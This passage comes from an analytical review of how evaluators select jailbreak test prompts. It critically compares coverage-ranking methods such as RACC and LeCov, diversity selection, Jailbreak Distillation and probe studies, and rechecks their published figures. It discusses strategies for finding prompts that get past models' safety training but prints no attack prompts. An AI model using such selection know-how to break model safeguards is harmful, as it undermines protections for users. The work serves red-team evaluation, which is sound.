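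The choice of encoder also affects the diversity score. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, a set of prompts that used many templates but dealt only with economic harm scored 0.50 with general sentence encoders. A set that varied both template and topic scored only slightly higher, at 0.56. With the safety classifier LLaMA-Guard as the encoder, the scores were 0.05 and 0.16.

Embeddings from a safety classifier could therefore be a useful compromise, because they carry some information about harm and require access only to the classifier's internals, not the target model's. But LLaMA-Guard embeddings could miss the case where one request succeeds through several unrelated templates. An evaluator who cares about both harm and template could measure distance with a sentence encoder and with a classifier, then add the two distances. Removing benign prompts with a classifier before running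 farthest-first would also prevent it from selecting the soup recipe.

### Comparisons on classifiers and code models

Three studies from 2026 test selection methods on classifiers and other small models, but none uses jailbreak prompts. The broadest, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, compares 15 methods on handwritten digits, steering angles for self-driving cars, film reviews and Android apps. It covers 30 combinations of model and test data, 17 of which include altered or unfamiliar inputs. The table shows averages over all 30, with budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 tests.

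| Method | Failures found | Clusters of failures | Error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.6 | 4.01 | 1.9 points |
| Geometric diversity | 21.8 | 3.95 | 2.2 points |
| Cluster-then-pick (PACE) | 19.3 | 3.64 | 3.3 points |
| Neuron coverage | 23.9 | 4.79 | 15.5 points |

Selecting tests for geometric diversity gave almost the same results as random selection. It estimated accuracy nearly as well, but found no more failures or clusters of failures. Spreading tests across all kinds of input helps find failures only if the failures are in the less common kinds.

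A coverage criterion can beat random selection on one task and do worse on another, which the overall average for neuron coverage doesn't show. On steering angles, neuron coverage found 66 failures on average, compared with 38 for random selection. On the classifiers, it found only about 9, compared with 16.

The film reviews also show why counting failures isn't enough. On the four models tested with unaltered reviews, DSA found 116 to 124 failures, but they formed only 2 to 2.5 clusters on average. Random selection found 18 to 25 failures, which formed 2.75 to 4 clusters. DSA may therefore have exposed fewer different faults, despite finding five or six times as many failures.

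The counts of individual failures are probably more reliable than the cluster counts. In one Android setting, random selection averages 0.25 failures but 4.25 clusters, which is impossible if every cluster contains a failure. Two of the text settings also have identical cluster counts for all 15 methods.

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) tested 17 fine-tuned language models that classify computer code. The three tasks were finding pieces of code that do the same thing, detecting security vulnerabilities and identifying technical debt, which is code that will be hard to maintain. Each method selected 200 tests, and the researchers repeated every experiment 30 times.

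One of their methods uses farthest-first to divide the tests into groups, then samples at random within each group. It measures distance on a single risk score, such as the model's confidence, instead of a text embedding. The ranges below cover seven risk scores.

| Task | Failures, random | Failures, farthest-first groups | Error, random | Error, farthest-first groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching code | 40.6 | 39.0–42.1 | 2.5 points | 1.9–2.3 points |
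| Technical debt | 79.8 | 79.0–80.3 | 3.4 points | 2.1–3.0 points |
| Vulnerabilities | about 77 | 75.7–77.5 | 3.4 points | 2.8–3.3 points |

The vulnerability figure for random sampling follows from the models' accuracy on the full test set. As with geometric diversity, spreading the tests out did not reveal more failures. It did improve the accuracy estimate on all three tasks, because the groups had different failure rates and the method sampled from each.

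Methods that looked for failures could find many more than random sampling, but they usually estimated accuracy less well. One method that gave riskier inputs a higher chance of selection found up to 94 failures on the vulnerability task, but its accuracy estimates were off by 12.5 to 16.7 points even after weighting. Another method, which moved tests toward groups with high failure rates as results came in, had a much smaller trade-off. On the technical debt task, its best version found 126 failures, 58% more than random sampling, with an error of 4.0 points compared with 3.4 for random sampling.

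*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a new ranking method with 23 others on image and text classifiers. The new method ranks inputs higher if they could belong to two classes or are unlike the training data. Its APFD ranged from 56 to 96 on a 0-to-100 scale and was the best in 14 of 18 cases. The comparison did not include random order or text diversity, but a random order would average about 50 because each misclassified input counts as a separate fault.

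Greedy ordering by neuron coverage scored between 49.3 and 50.9 in all 18 cases, which is what a random order would achieve. Coverage probably saturates, so most of the order depends on how ties are broken. Scores for one-shot ranking by neuron coverage varied far more, from 25 to 69. If a comparison leaves out random order, a coverage method can look merely weaker than its rivals when it may be no better than random.

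### Why these results may not transfer

The most successful methods in these studies depend on features that jailbreak tests lack. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so its confidence in each label directly indicates possible errors. DSA also needs labeled training data. A language model can write a harmful response with complete confidence, and a judge must decide afterwards whether it counts as a failure. Asgari and colleagues excluded code-generation tasks because existing confidence and uncertainty scores don't apply directly to generated text.

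Diversity may be more useful for jailbreak prompts than for these classifiers. Jailbreak pools are probably much more repetitive than an ordinary image test set, so avoiding near-duplicates should save more tests. But they can also contain benign prompts and failed attacks with unusual wording, and a diversity method would rank these near the top. Which effect is larger probably varies from pool to pool.

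### Selecting jailbreak prompts from a pool

*Jailbreak Distillation* tests selection on actual jailbreak prompts. The researchers took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and used existing attack methods to turn them into a large pool of prompts. They then tried the prompts on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and selected 500 in four ways:

- Random selection ignores the results on the four models.
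- RankBySuccess takes the prompts that worked on the most models.
- BestPerGoal goes through the 200 requests in turn and takes the most successful unused prompt for each, until it has 500.
- CombinedSelection takes the most successful prompt for each request, then fills the remaining 300 places by success alone.

The researchers ran the selected prompts on ten other models. The table shows the average results for single-message prompts. A request counts as broken if at least one of its prompts succeeds.

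| Method | ASR | Requests broken | Requests included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 66.7% | 95% |
| RankBySuccess | 81.8% | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| BestPerGoal | 73.3% | 85.4% | 100% |
| CombinedSelection | 80.3% | 81.0% | 100% |

RankBySuccess produced about 409 failures per model, compared with 266 for random selection, but both broke about 133 of the 200 requests. The extra failures were repeats, because RankBySuccess had left out 45 requests. BestPerGoal produced fewer failures than RankBySuccess but broke 37 more requests. If each broken request counts as a distinct failure, selecting by past success alone was no better than random selection here, but combining it with balance across requests was much better.

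The result was less extreme for attacks spanning several messages. RankBySuccess broke 76.1% of requests and random selection broke 59.5%, so past success did help find distinct failures. BestPerGoal was still the best, at 85.5%.

BestPerGoal uses both balance across requests and past success, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A rough calculation suggests that balance alone could matter. Suppose each single-message prompt independently had a 53.1% chance of success and the pool had the same number of prompts for each request. Then 500 prompts chosen at random would break about 74% of the requests, while 500 split evenly, with two or three per request, would break about 84%. The actual benefit may be smaller because some requests are harder than others, so successes are not independent. Still, a random sample stratified by request would be an easy and useful baseline.

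Random selection was also the best of the four methods at distinguishing models on single-message attacks. With it, the confidence intervals for ASR did not overlap for 86.7% of model pairs, compared with 71.1% for RankBySuccess. Models are hard to distinguish when nearly every prompt works on nearly all of them.

*Jailbreak Distillation* did not include farthest-first selection, geometric diversity or concept coverage. Neither that paper nor the three studies of classifiers and code models compares concept coverage with embedding diversity on the same pool. Wei and colleagues report no random or text-diversity baseline for the RACC rankings. So we can't tell from the available results whether selecting prompts using the target model's internals finds more distinct failures than selecting them using a text encoder.

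## Does safety-concept coverage track real weaknesses?

Ranking prompts by safety-concept coverage helps an evaluator only if coverage has something to do with how the target model fails. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The directions that RACC extracts from hidden states stand for safety concepts.
2. Duplicates and benign prompts add little coverage, while successful attacks add a lot.
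3. If two suites have the same number of prompts, the one with more coverage finds more failures.
4. The results carry over to models other than the one whose hidden states the evaluator read.

Coverage ranking can be useful even if its premise is only partly true. For example, if the directions represented only topics, the ranking would still spread the tests over many topics.

### What the directions represent

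Wei and colleagues label five of the ten leading directions for Vicuna on OR-Bench as deception, workplace harassment, sexual content, weapons and self-harm, based on the prompts that activate each one most. The two example prompts for deception come from different OR-Bench categories, so the labels don't simply repeat the benchmark's own.

However, the example prompts for a direction also tend to have similar wording. Both prompts for deception ask for a tutorial or a step-by-step guide. Both prompts for sexual content start with "Explain the concept of", and the two for weapons differ only in the weapon they name. A direction could reflect topic, phrasing or both, and we can't tell which from these examples. The other 59 directions have no published labels.

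Two experiments with suites of 100 OR-Bench prompts are more informative. In one, Wei and colleagues varied the number of harm categories in the suite. In the other, they built the calibration set from only two categories, then tested suites that contained both, one or neither. They repeated this for five pairs of categories. The table shows the effect on ER, the average of the six RACC criteria, and on EN, the neuron-level average.

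| Change to the suite | ER | EN |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harm categories instead of 2 | +21.0% | −3.9% |
| 10 harm categories instead of 2 | +52.2% | +1.1% |
| One category matches the calibration set instead of both | −10.1% | +9.8% |
| Neither category matches | −25.1% | +3.1% |

RACC's directions carry information about topic, but a suite that shared no categories with the calibration set still had about 75% as much coverage as one that fully matched it, so much of what RACC measures is not specific to the calibrated topics. The lower coverage is also a drawback for ranking. Prompts about a kind of harm missing from the calibration set will tend to rank lower, even though an evaluator may most want to find failures that earlier tests missed.

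Neither experiment includes a text encoder, which would probably also rate a suite with ten topics as more varied than one with two.

### Evidence from probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful prompts from benign ones on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. On new prompts from the training datasets, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate. On two harmful datasets not used in training, they classified only 0% to 43% of the prompts as harmful.

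Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of the prompts correctly. They had apparently learned how harmful prompts are usually worded. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on familiar datasets.

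Zeming Wei is first author of the RACC paper and joint first author of *False Sense of Security*. The RACC paper cites *False Sense of Security* among studies that demonstrate safety representations, and adds that such representations can generalize to unseen prompts. However, *False Sense of Security* found that probes did not generalize to unseen prompts.

RACC never learns a boundary between harmful and benign prompts, so it is not a probe. It also takes its calibration prompts from the benchmark it is testing, so it may avoid the problem of unfamiliar datasets. An evaluator who calibrates on one corpus and ranks prompts from another would not have this protection.

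Two other results from Wang and colleagues are closer to RACC's method, which uses both middle layers and PCA. Probes that used a middle layer still recognized only 32% to 46% of the unseen harmful prompts. When the researchers plotted the hidden states using PCA, the harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites fell into the same clusters. Wei and colleagues did not measure how much coverage the harmless rewrites add, which would be a useful check.

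More recent results are more favorable to probes. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 benchmarks and three open models, testing each probe on a dataset left out of its training. Their score is the probability that the probe ranks a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. On Llama-3.1-8B, this was 80% to 83% for three of the datasets, including HarmBench. On Qwen3.5-9B, it was around 95%.

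The different measures probably explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues counted correct answers at a fixed cutoff, while David and Fomin measured only how well the probes ordered prompts. A probe can order prompts well even if its cutoff is wrong for a new dataset. A ranking needs only the order, but SFC and PCC use fixed activation thresholds, which could also be wrong for a new dataset.

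David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. Adding an instruction to classify the prompt improved the average score by up to four percentage points. On two of the models, the instruction worked about equally well with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" as with "malicious" and "benign".

### Features that predict success

Recognizing a harmful request is different from predicting whether it will get past the model's training. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained probes to make that prediction. They used 10,800 jailbreak attempts, built from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, on five open models. The probes read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On an equal mix of successes and failures, the probes were correct more than 80% of the time on three models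 and at least 70% on the other two.

The probes did much worse on attack methods that were not in their training data. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attack methods exploit different features of a prompt. A calibration set with only a few attack methods may therefore produce directions that miss the features that other methods exploit.

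They also conclude that models encode these features non-linearly. This matters for RACC because its concept activations are linear, meaning each one is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. A weighted sum can't fully capture a feature that depends on two numbers being high together, for example.

The probe results only weakly support this conclusion. When Kirch and colleagues trained probes on one layer and tested them on the others, non-linear probes were more accurate than linear ones on all five models, but by at most three percentage points. Their experiments that directly changed the hidden states provide stronger evidence.

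The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the first premise. RACC's directions carry information about topic, probably mixed with wording, so they could help an evaluator spread tests over different kinds of request. There is much less reason to think they represent the weaknesses that let an attack succeed.

### What different prompts add to coverage

Wei and colleagues tested the second premise with controlled suites. They started with a plain suite of harmful prompts from one benchmark and added the same number of prompts of one type at a time:

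- ordinary harmful prompts from the same benchmark
- rewordings of prompts already in the suite, written by Vicuna
- benign instructions from Alpaca
- prompts from the same benchmark that had succeeded against the target model

The scores on Qwen suggest that the SORRY-Bench suites had 200 prompts and that each addition had 50. The table shows the average growth in coverage on three 7-billion-parameter models (Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5).

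| Prompts added | ER, SORRY-Bench | ER, OR-Bench | EN, SORRY-Bench | EN, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful | 5.82% | 11.02% | 8.75% | 7.90% |
| Rewordings | 1.74% | 6.74% | 7.77% | 21.65% |
| Benign | 0.76% | 2.68% | 21.56% | 43.26% |
| Successful attacks | 7.67% | 17.89% | 9.60% | 12.89% |

RACC's biggest advantage over neuron-level coverage is with benign prompts. They added almost nothing to RACC's measure (ER) but raised the neuron-level measure (EN) more than any other prompt type did. An evaluator who ranked a mixed pool by neuron-level coverage could therefore run benign prompts first.

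The results for rewordings are less consistent. On SORRY-Bench, they added less than a third as much to ER as ordinary harmful prompts did, but on OR-Bench they added about 61% as much.

On average, successful attacks raised ER 1.3 times as much as ordinary harmful prompts did on SORRY-Bench and 1.6 times as much on OR-Bench. But they also raised EN, the neuron-level measure, 1.6 times as much on OR-Bench. The results differed widely between models. On Vicuna with SORRY-Bench, ordinary prompts raised ER by 7.62% and successful attacks by 7.63%.

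Some of the ordinary prompts may also succeed against the target model, which would narrow the gap.

### Repeated runs and other settings

Wei and colleagues report results for Vicuna on SORRY-Bench with default settings four times, once in the main comparison and three times as a reference point for other settings. The table shows the growth in ER for each of the four times. The last column averages the six criteria, which the paper reports separately.

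| Prompts added | Main comparison | Calibration-size test | Number-of-directions test | Criterion-settings test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful | 7.62% | 5.76% | 7.65% | 7.51% |
| Rewordings | 1.30% | 2.79% | 6.35% | 1.62% |
| Benign | 1.00% | 0.22% | 5.01% | 1.32% |
| Successful attacks | 7.63% | 10.20% | 7.94% | 4.53% |

The differences probably come from the random choice of prompts. Benign prompts always added the least coverage, from 0.2% to 5%. Successful attacks added 4.4 percentage points more than ordinary prompts in one run and 3 points less in another. With this much variation, a single run can't establish that attacks add more on Vicuna.

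The criterion-settings test also covers OR-Bench, where the result is worse. With default settings, successful attacks raised ER by 2.9%, less than the 3.5% from rewordings of prompts already in the suite. Ordinary harmful prompts raised it by 7.0% and benign prompts by 0.9%.

The same pattern appears across the other settings. The test made 48 comparisons, using six criteria with four settings each on two benchmarks. Ordinary prompts added more coverage than successful attacks in 39 comparisons and less in six, with three ties. Some comparisons are repeats, because the automatic settings often match the defaults. Without the automatic settings, ordinary prompts added more coverage in 29 of 36 comparisons and less in four.

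In the paper's tables for SFC, TKFC and FIC, successful attacks added more coverage than ordinary prompts in only one of 24 comparisons. This contradicts Wei and colleagues' statement that, for these criteria, the gain from successful attacks "consistently and substantially exceeds" the gain from the other additions in every setting.

All these extra tests used Vicuna, the 7-billion-parameter model with the smallest advantage for attacks in the main comparison. The advantage may be real on Llama-2 and Qwen, where it ranged from about 2 to 9 percentage points, but confirming this would require repeated runs.

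Differences in topic could explain why ordinary prompts often add more coverage. The requests a model answers may come mostly from a few milder categories, while a random sample of harmful prompts covers a wider range of topics. If coverage mainly reflects topic, the random sample will add more coverage, even if fewer of its prompts succeed.

### Harmless prompts at the top

For each criterion, Wei and colleagues also show the prompt that adds most to coverage on Vicuna with OR-Bench. The top prompt for PCC is the question about protecting user data from hackers, and the top prompt for CBC asks for advice about solo sex. The CBC prompt lies 18.45 from the nearest cluster center, about 2.3 times the distance at which CBC starts counting a prompt. Neither prompt asks for anything harmful, although both come from the benchmark's toxic set.

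Wei and colleagues say that the data-protection question exposes interactions between concepts such as data theft and deception. It may instead score highly because it is unusual, since it is the only one of the six top prompts about the model itself. CBC is expected to give unusual prompts high scores.

An evaluator who ranked this pool by PCC with no base set would run the data-protection question first, with little chance of finding a failure. The good results with Alpaca therefore don't show that RACC ignores harmless prompts in general.

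### From coverage to failures

The controlled suites measure how much coverage is added by prompts that have already succeeded, whereas a ranking has to use coverage to look for prompts that will succeed.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 prompts succeed, and that 80% of the successful prompts have a high coverage gain, compared with 30% of the others. Then 40 successful prompts and 285 unsuccessful ones have a high gain, so only about 12% of high-gain prompts succeed. This is more than double the 5% success rate of the whole pool, so the ranking helps, but much less than the 80% figure might suggest.

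Among the controlled suites, the closest test of the third premise is a version in which Wei and colleagues kept the suite size fixed by replacing prompts instead of adding them. Replacing some plain prompts with successful attacks raised ER by 3.3% on SORRY-Bench and 11.3% on OR-Bench. Suites with more successes therefore had more coverage on average, but we can't infer from this how many successes to expect in a high-coverage suite.

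### Coverage at a fixed suite size in ordinary software

Software testers have studied this question for decades. The main difficulty is that adding tests to a suite usually raises both its coverage and the number of faults it finds, so coverage can appear to predict faults when suite size explains both.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, controlled for suite size by drawing 31,000 random suites from the tests of five large Java programs. Each suite had a fixed size between 3 and 3,000 tests. They made thousands of small artificial changes, called mutants, to each program and counted how many each suite detected.

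The correlation between coverage and mutants detected was 0.79 to 0.95 when suite size was ignored, but usually low to moderate at a fixed size. It fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, depending on the suite size and type of coverage, and from about 0.85 to almost zero for Joda Time. Stricter forms of coverage predicted detection no better than statement coverage.

Other studies that control for test suite size also have mixed results. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes Namin and Andrews's earlier study of C and C++ programs, in which coverage was only sometimes correlated with effectiveness among test suites of the same size.

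Holmes later joined Chen, Gopinath and others in criticizing this kind of experiment, in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They argue that correlations measured at a fixed suite size can be misleading. Developers don't build suites by drawing a set number of tests at random, and fixing the size restricts the range of coverage, which can make a real relationship look weak.

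Another problem with studies of single faults is that each suite either finds the fault or misses it, and the correlation between a yes-or-no result and a coverage score can't reach 1. If the scores are normally distributed, the maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites find the fault, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do. A correlation of 0.5 could therefore be close to the highest possible value. This problem matters less for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of many mutants that each suite detected.

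Chen and colleagues suggest comparing selection methods directly. For each of 231 real faults, they went through the available tests in random order and kept only those that added coverage. They repeated this 100 times per fault and compared the resulting suites with random ones of the same size. On average, the suites selected for coverage were more likely to find the fault.

They also found that fault-finding suites lost much of their ability to find the fault when reduced to smaller suites with the same coverage. Coverage was useful for choosing which tests to run first, but it was a poor guide to which tests were safe to drop. In jailbreak testing, then, an evaluator shouldn't treat a model as safe because a suite with full coverage found no failures.

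### Tests written by language models

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) revisited the question in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* with more than 100,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. The models saw either the buggy or the corrected code.

Coverage was informative for comparing models when they wrote tests from correct code to catch bugs that later changes might introduce, but it was unreliable when the code already contained the bug the tests were supposed to find. Suite size mattered much less than in the earlier studies.

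Jailbreak testing resembles the second case because the weaknesses are already in the target model. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a language model that writes tests from buggy code may treat the bug as correct behavior, while a jailbreak judge follows a separate rule for what counts as a failure.

### Coverage in neural networks

The evidence that coverage tracks real flaws is weaker for neural networks than for ordinary software. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can bring neuron coverage close to 100%, and that unusual behavior still turns up after coverage is full. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that whether neuron coverage beats random selection depends on the task.

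RACC counts different items from these criteria, so their results don't settle whether RACC works. They do mean an evaluator can't assume that a higher coverage score leads to more failures. Chen and colleagues' method would also suit jailbreak prompts. An evaluator would select prompts by coverage gain, draw random suites of the same size from the same pool, and compare the number of distinct failures. If the prompts vary a lot in length, the suites should also have the same total length.

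### Applying RACC to other models

The fourth premise could mean that RACC works when an evaluator reapplies it to a different open model, with new hidden states and a new calibration. It could also mean that a ranking from one model finds failures in another, which would make the method useful for closed models.

The evidence for reapplying RACC comes from the three models with 7 billion parameters and Vicuna-13b, a larger version of one of them. On Vicuna-13b, benign prompts raised ER by only 0.14% on SORRY-Bench and 1.27% on OR-Bench. Successful attacks raised it by 5.88% on SORRY-Bench, compared with 3.25% for ordinary prompts. On OR-Bench the two were almost equal, at 5.14% and 5.04%. The small increase for benign prompts therefore carries over to the larger model better than the gap between successful attacks and ordinary prompts.

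The tests cover a narrow range of models. Llama-2 and Vicuna date from 2023, and many current models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. The probe results give little reason to expect size alone to help. Wang and colleagues found that probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model recognized at most 17% of the harmful prompts from new datasets, compared with up to 42% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

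### Ranking with a substitute model

To test a closed model, an evaluator could rank the prompts on an open model and then run the top ones on the closed model. Wei and colleagues did not test this. All their experiments use hidden states from the target model.

Results from other studies are mixed. In the *Jailbreak Distillation* experiments, prompts that had worked on four small open models also worked on other models more often than random prompts did, so models share some weaknesses. But *Jailbreak Distillation* selected those prompts using the small models' test results, not their hidden states.

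Kirch and colleagues applied the same 35 attack methods to the same requests on five models. The median success rate ranged from 2% to 26% depending on the model, and four different methods had the highest success rate on at least one model. Results from a substitute model could therefore be misleading about which attack methods work on the target, even if the two models represent the topics of the requests similarly.

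As a preliminary check, an evaluator could rank the same pool using the hidden states of two open models and compare the orders. This requires no responses and no judge. If the orders differ greatly, a ranking from either model is unlikely to work well for a third. If they agree, the evaluator would still need to run the top prompts on another model and compare the distinct failures with those from a random sample.

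If very different models put the prompts in nearly the same order, that order probably depends mostly on the prompts' text. A text encoder might then rank them just as well, without a calibration set or access to any model's hidden states.

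## Do coverage-ranked suites find more attacks?

An evaluator could test coverage ranking directly by ordering a pool of jailbreak prompts by coverage gain, running the first B, and comparing the distinct failures with those from a random sample of the same size. Experiments from 2024 and 2026 come close to this, but none compares a coverage ranking of jailbreak prompts with a random order.

### Separating attacks from paraphrases

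In 2024, Zhou and colleagues used neuron coverage to classify 1,000 prompts as worth running or redundant. Half were attack prompts from JailBreakV-28K, and half were paraphrases of everyday questions in their base suite. They counted a prompt as worth running if it added more coverage than the average paraphrase did.

| Model | Paraphrases below the threshold | Attacks above the threshold | Average |
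|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 91.6% | 77.6% | 84.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 83.4% | 97.8% | 90.6% |
| Pythia-12B | 72.6% | 94.6% | 83.6% |

Sorting at random would average 50%, so the threshold clearly works for this task. The threshold was set and tested on the same 500 paraphrases, which may make the results in the first column look slightly better than they are.

This task is much easier than ranking harmful prompts, though. On Llama-2, the filter keeps 489 of the 500 attacks, along with 83 paraphrases. An evaluator with a budget of 50 still has to choose among those attacks, and the experiment doesn't show whether the ones with larger gains succeed more often, because the labels came from the datasets, not from the models' responses. As in the earlier coverage tests, the threshold may also be detecting unusual text, and then a word count might have separated the two groups about as well.

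### A small trial with a random baseline

Zhou and colleagues compared coverage-guided and random selection in a small trial of prompt generation on Llama-2. For each method, a language model started with five jailbreak prompts and wrote 250 variants over five rounds. After each round, one method kept the variants that added most to coverage as the starting points for the next round, and the other chose them at random. The coverage-guided method produced 32 successes (12.8% of its variants) and the random one produced 12 (4.8%).

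Part of this gap probably has nothing to do with coverage. The coverage-guided method already led 6 to 2 after the first round, before the choice of variants could affect the results. It led 26 to 10 over the remaining four rounds, which is still a large difference. But all the variants descend from five prompts, so their results aren't independent, and repeating the experiment could give quite different results.

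The trial also measures only how many attacks succeed, not how many different kinds there are. Coverage determined which new prompts the language model wrote, so the trial can't show how well coverage would rank a fixed pool of prompts.

### Ranking by coverage in LeCov

*LeCov*, also from 2024, ranked existing tests by the coverage each achieved on its own, then selected the top 5%, 10% and 15%. The aim was to find the tests most likely to cause an error, so a near-duplicate of a high-scoring test ranked just as high. The paper compared nine coverage criteria with random selection and with DeepGini, MaxP and Margin, three methods that favor inputs on which a model is uncertain.

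Three of the four datasets test factual accuracy. The fourth, RealToxicityPrompts, concerns safety, but it consists of text for models to continue, not jailbreak prompts. A toxic continuation counts as a failure.

Xie and colleagues report mean absolute error and mean squared error, and lower is better for both. The two are equal on the toxicity data, which would happen if every test scored exactly 0 or 1, so the error there is probably the share of selected prompts that did not produce toxic text. The table shows the mean absolute error for three of the methods on Vicuna.

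| Method | TriviaQA, average of the three budgets | Toxicity, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| FHNC (neurons that are active repeatedly during the response) | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| KKAC (how extreme the attention outputs are) | 0.52 | 0.81 |

FHNC was the best method on Vicuna for all three factual datasets but did much worse than random on toxicity. If the interpretation of the error is right, only about 4% of the prompts it selected produced toxic text, compared with 15% for random selection and 19% for KKAC. The other two neuron-based criteria did about as badly as FHNC. A coverage criterion that finds factual errors can therefore be poor at finding safety failures.

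Coverage's best result on the Vicuna toxicity data is KKAC's small lead over random selection. But Xie and colleagues picked the strongest criteria after seeing the results, and with nine criteria, one could easily come out a few points ahead by luck.

*LeCov* is also a poor fit for a small testing budget. Its criteria require a response to every prompt in the pool, so the ranking only reduces the number of responses to judge. Longer responses give neurons more chances to become active, so some of the criteria may simply favor prompts that get long answers.

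### Filtering with a threshold in RACC

Wei and colleagues tested RACC on two pools of mostly harmful prompts. In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, one pool contained 50% new harmful prompts, 40% rewordings and 10% benign prompts. The other contained equal numbers of successful and failed jailbreak attempts. They filtered both pools by coverage gain, using the thresholds described earlier.

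The table shows averages over Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen. EI combines RACC's single-concept criteria, EC combines the other three, ER averages all six, and EN is the neuron-level score.

| Score | New prompts, SORRY-Bench | New prompts, OR-Bench | Successful attacks, SORRY-Bench | Successful attacks, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EI | 78% | 58% | 86% | 62% |
| EC | 68% | 74% | 83% | 69% |
| ER | 70% | 67% | 83% | 71% |
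| EN | 39% | 50% | 53% | 47% |

The attack figures are the share of selected prompts that succeeded, so chance is 50%. RACC did much better than chance on SORRY-Bench and moderately better on OR-Bench, while EN was close to chance on both.

The figures for new prompts are harder to interpret because the paper's description fits two different measures. If they are also shares of the selected prompts, chance is again 50%, and EN did worse than chance on SORRY-Bench. If they are instead the share of all new prompts that the filter kept, there is no fixed chance level, because a filter that kept the whole pool would score 100%.

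Some individual results are weaker than the averages. On Llama-2 with OR-Bench, EI, EC and ER scored 50%, 58% and 57% for new prompts, and EN scored 56%. Of the three RACC scores, EI was the best at finding new prompts on SORRY-Bench but the worst on OR-Bench, and an evaluator would have to choose a score before seeing any results.

Thresholds also make it hard to compare methods fairly, because each method may select a different number of prompts. A strict threshold that keeps ten prompts can easily have a higher success rate than a loose one that keeps 200.

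EC and ER both scored 100% for attacks on Qwen with SORRY-Bench, but that result would be much less impressive if they had selected only a handful of prompts rather than hundreds. Suppose the evaluator updates coverage after accepting each prompt, and the base set covers as much as Qwen's plain suite did in the controlled tests. SCC could then grow by at most 37%, PCC by almost nothing and CBC by at most 96%, for an average of 44% for EC. With a threshold of 1%, at most 44 prompts could pass, and probably far fewer.

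### Ranking batches in the revised paper

The revised paper ranks batches of prompts instead of using a threshold, so all methods can be compared after the same number of batches. In the first experiment, half of the prompts in the pool are valid, and the rest are rewordings and benign prompts.

| Measure | RACC | EN | Chance | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, SORRY-Bench | 0.667 (EI) | 0.340 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
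| Valid ratio after half the batches, SORRY-Bench | 0.747 (EI) | 0.253 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUC, OR-Bench | 0.613 (ER) | 0.403 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

EI's AUC on SORRY-Bench is nearly double EN's, but this overstates the benefit of RACC because EN ranks worse than random. An evaluator who shuffled the batches would, on average, do better than one who used EN. Chance is the more useful comparison:

share of the possible improvement = (AUC − 0.5) ÷ (0.75 − 0.5)

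EI achieves 67% of the possible improvement on SORRY-Bench, and ER achieves 45% on OR-Bench. On the valid ratio, EI achieves 49%. These gains over a random order are substantial, but they are in finding valid prompts, which the target model may still refuse.

EN's order is also surprisingly informative when reversed. Reversing an order changes its AUC from A to 1 − A, so the reversed EN order would score 0.660 on SORRY-Bench, against 0.667 for EI, with the same valid ratio as EI (0.747). On OR-Bench, it would score 0.597, against 0.613 for ER.

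This is probably because EN tends to rank benign prompts near the top, as the controlled suites suggested. Reversing EN's ranking would not be reliable in general, since the better direction could change in a pool with few benign prompts. But the result does mean that RACC's good scores on this task don't depend on safety concepts alone. Neuron-level coverage contains almost as much information about which of these prompts are valid, and simple features of the text might too.

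### Checking the AUC scale

The two-thirds figure assumes that AUC is the plain area under the cumulative curve. The valid ratio provides a partial check. Let a be the share of valid prompts found after half of the batches. The area is smallest if the invalid prompts come first within each half of the order, and largest if the valid prompts do. With half of the pool valid, this gives:

1/4 + a²/2 ≤ area ≤ 1/4 + a − a²/2

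For EI, a is 0.747, so the area must be between 0.53 and 0.72. The reported area of 0.667 is within that range. For EN, the limits are 0.28 and 0.47, and the reported 0.340 is also within them.

Another convention divides the area by the best possible area. EI's plain area would then be 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.50. This is below the minimum, so this convention is unlikely unless the curve has very few points.

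The numbers are consistent with AUC meaning the area under the ROC curve, which would put EI's plain area at 0.58. EN would still be worse than random, but EI would have achieved only a third of the possible improvement. The two-thirds figure therefore depends on how the released code calculates AUC, which is worth checking before relying on it.

### Finding successful attacks

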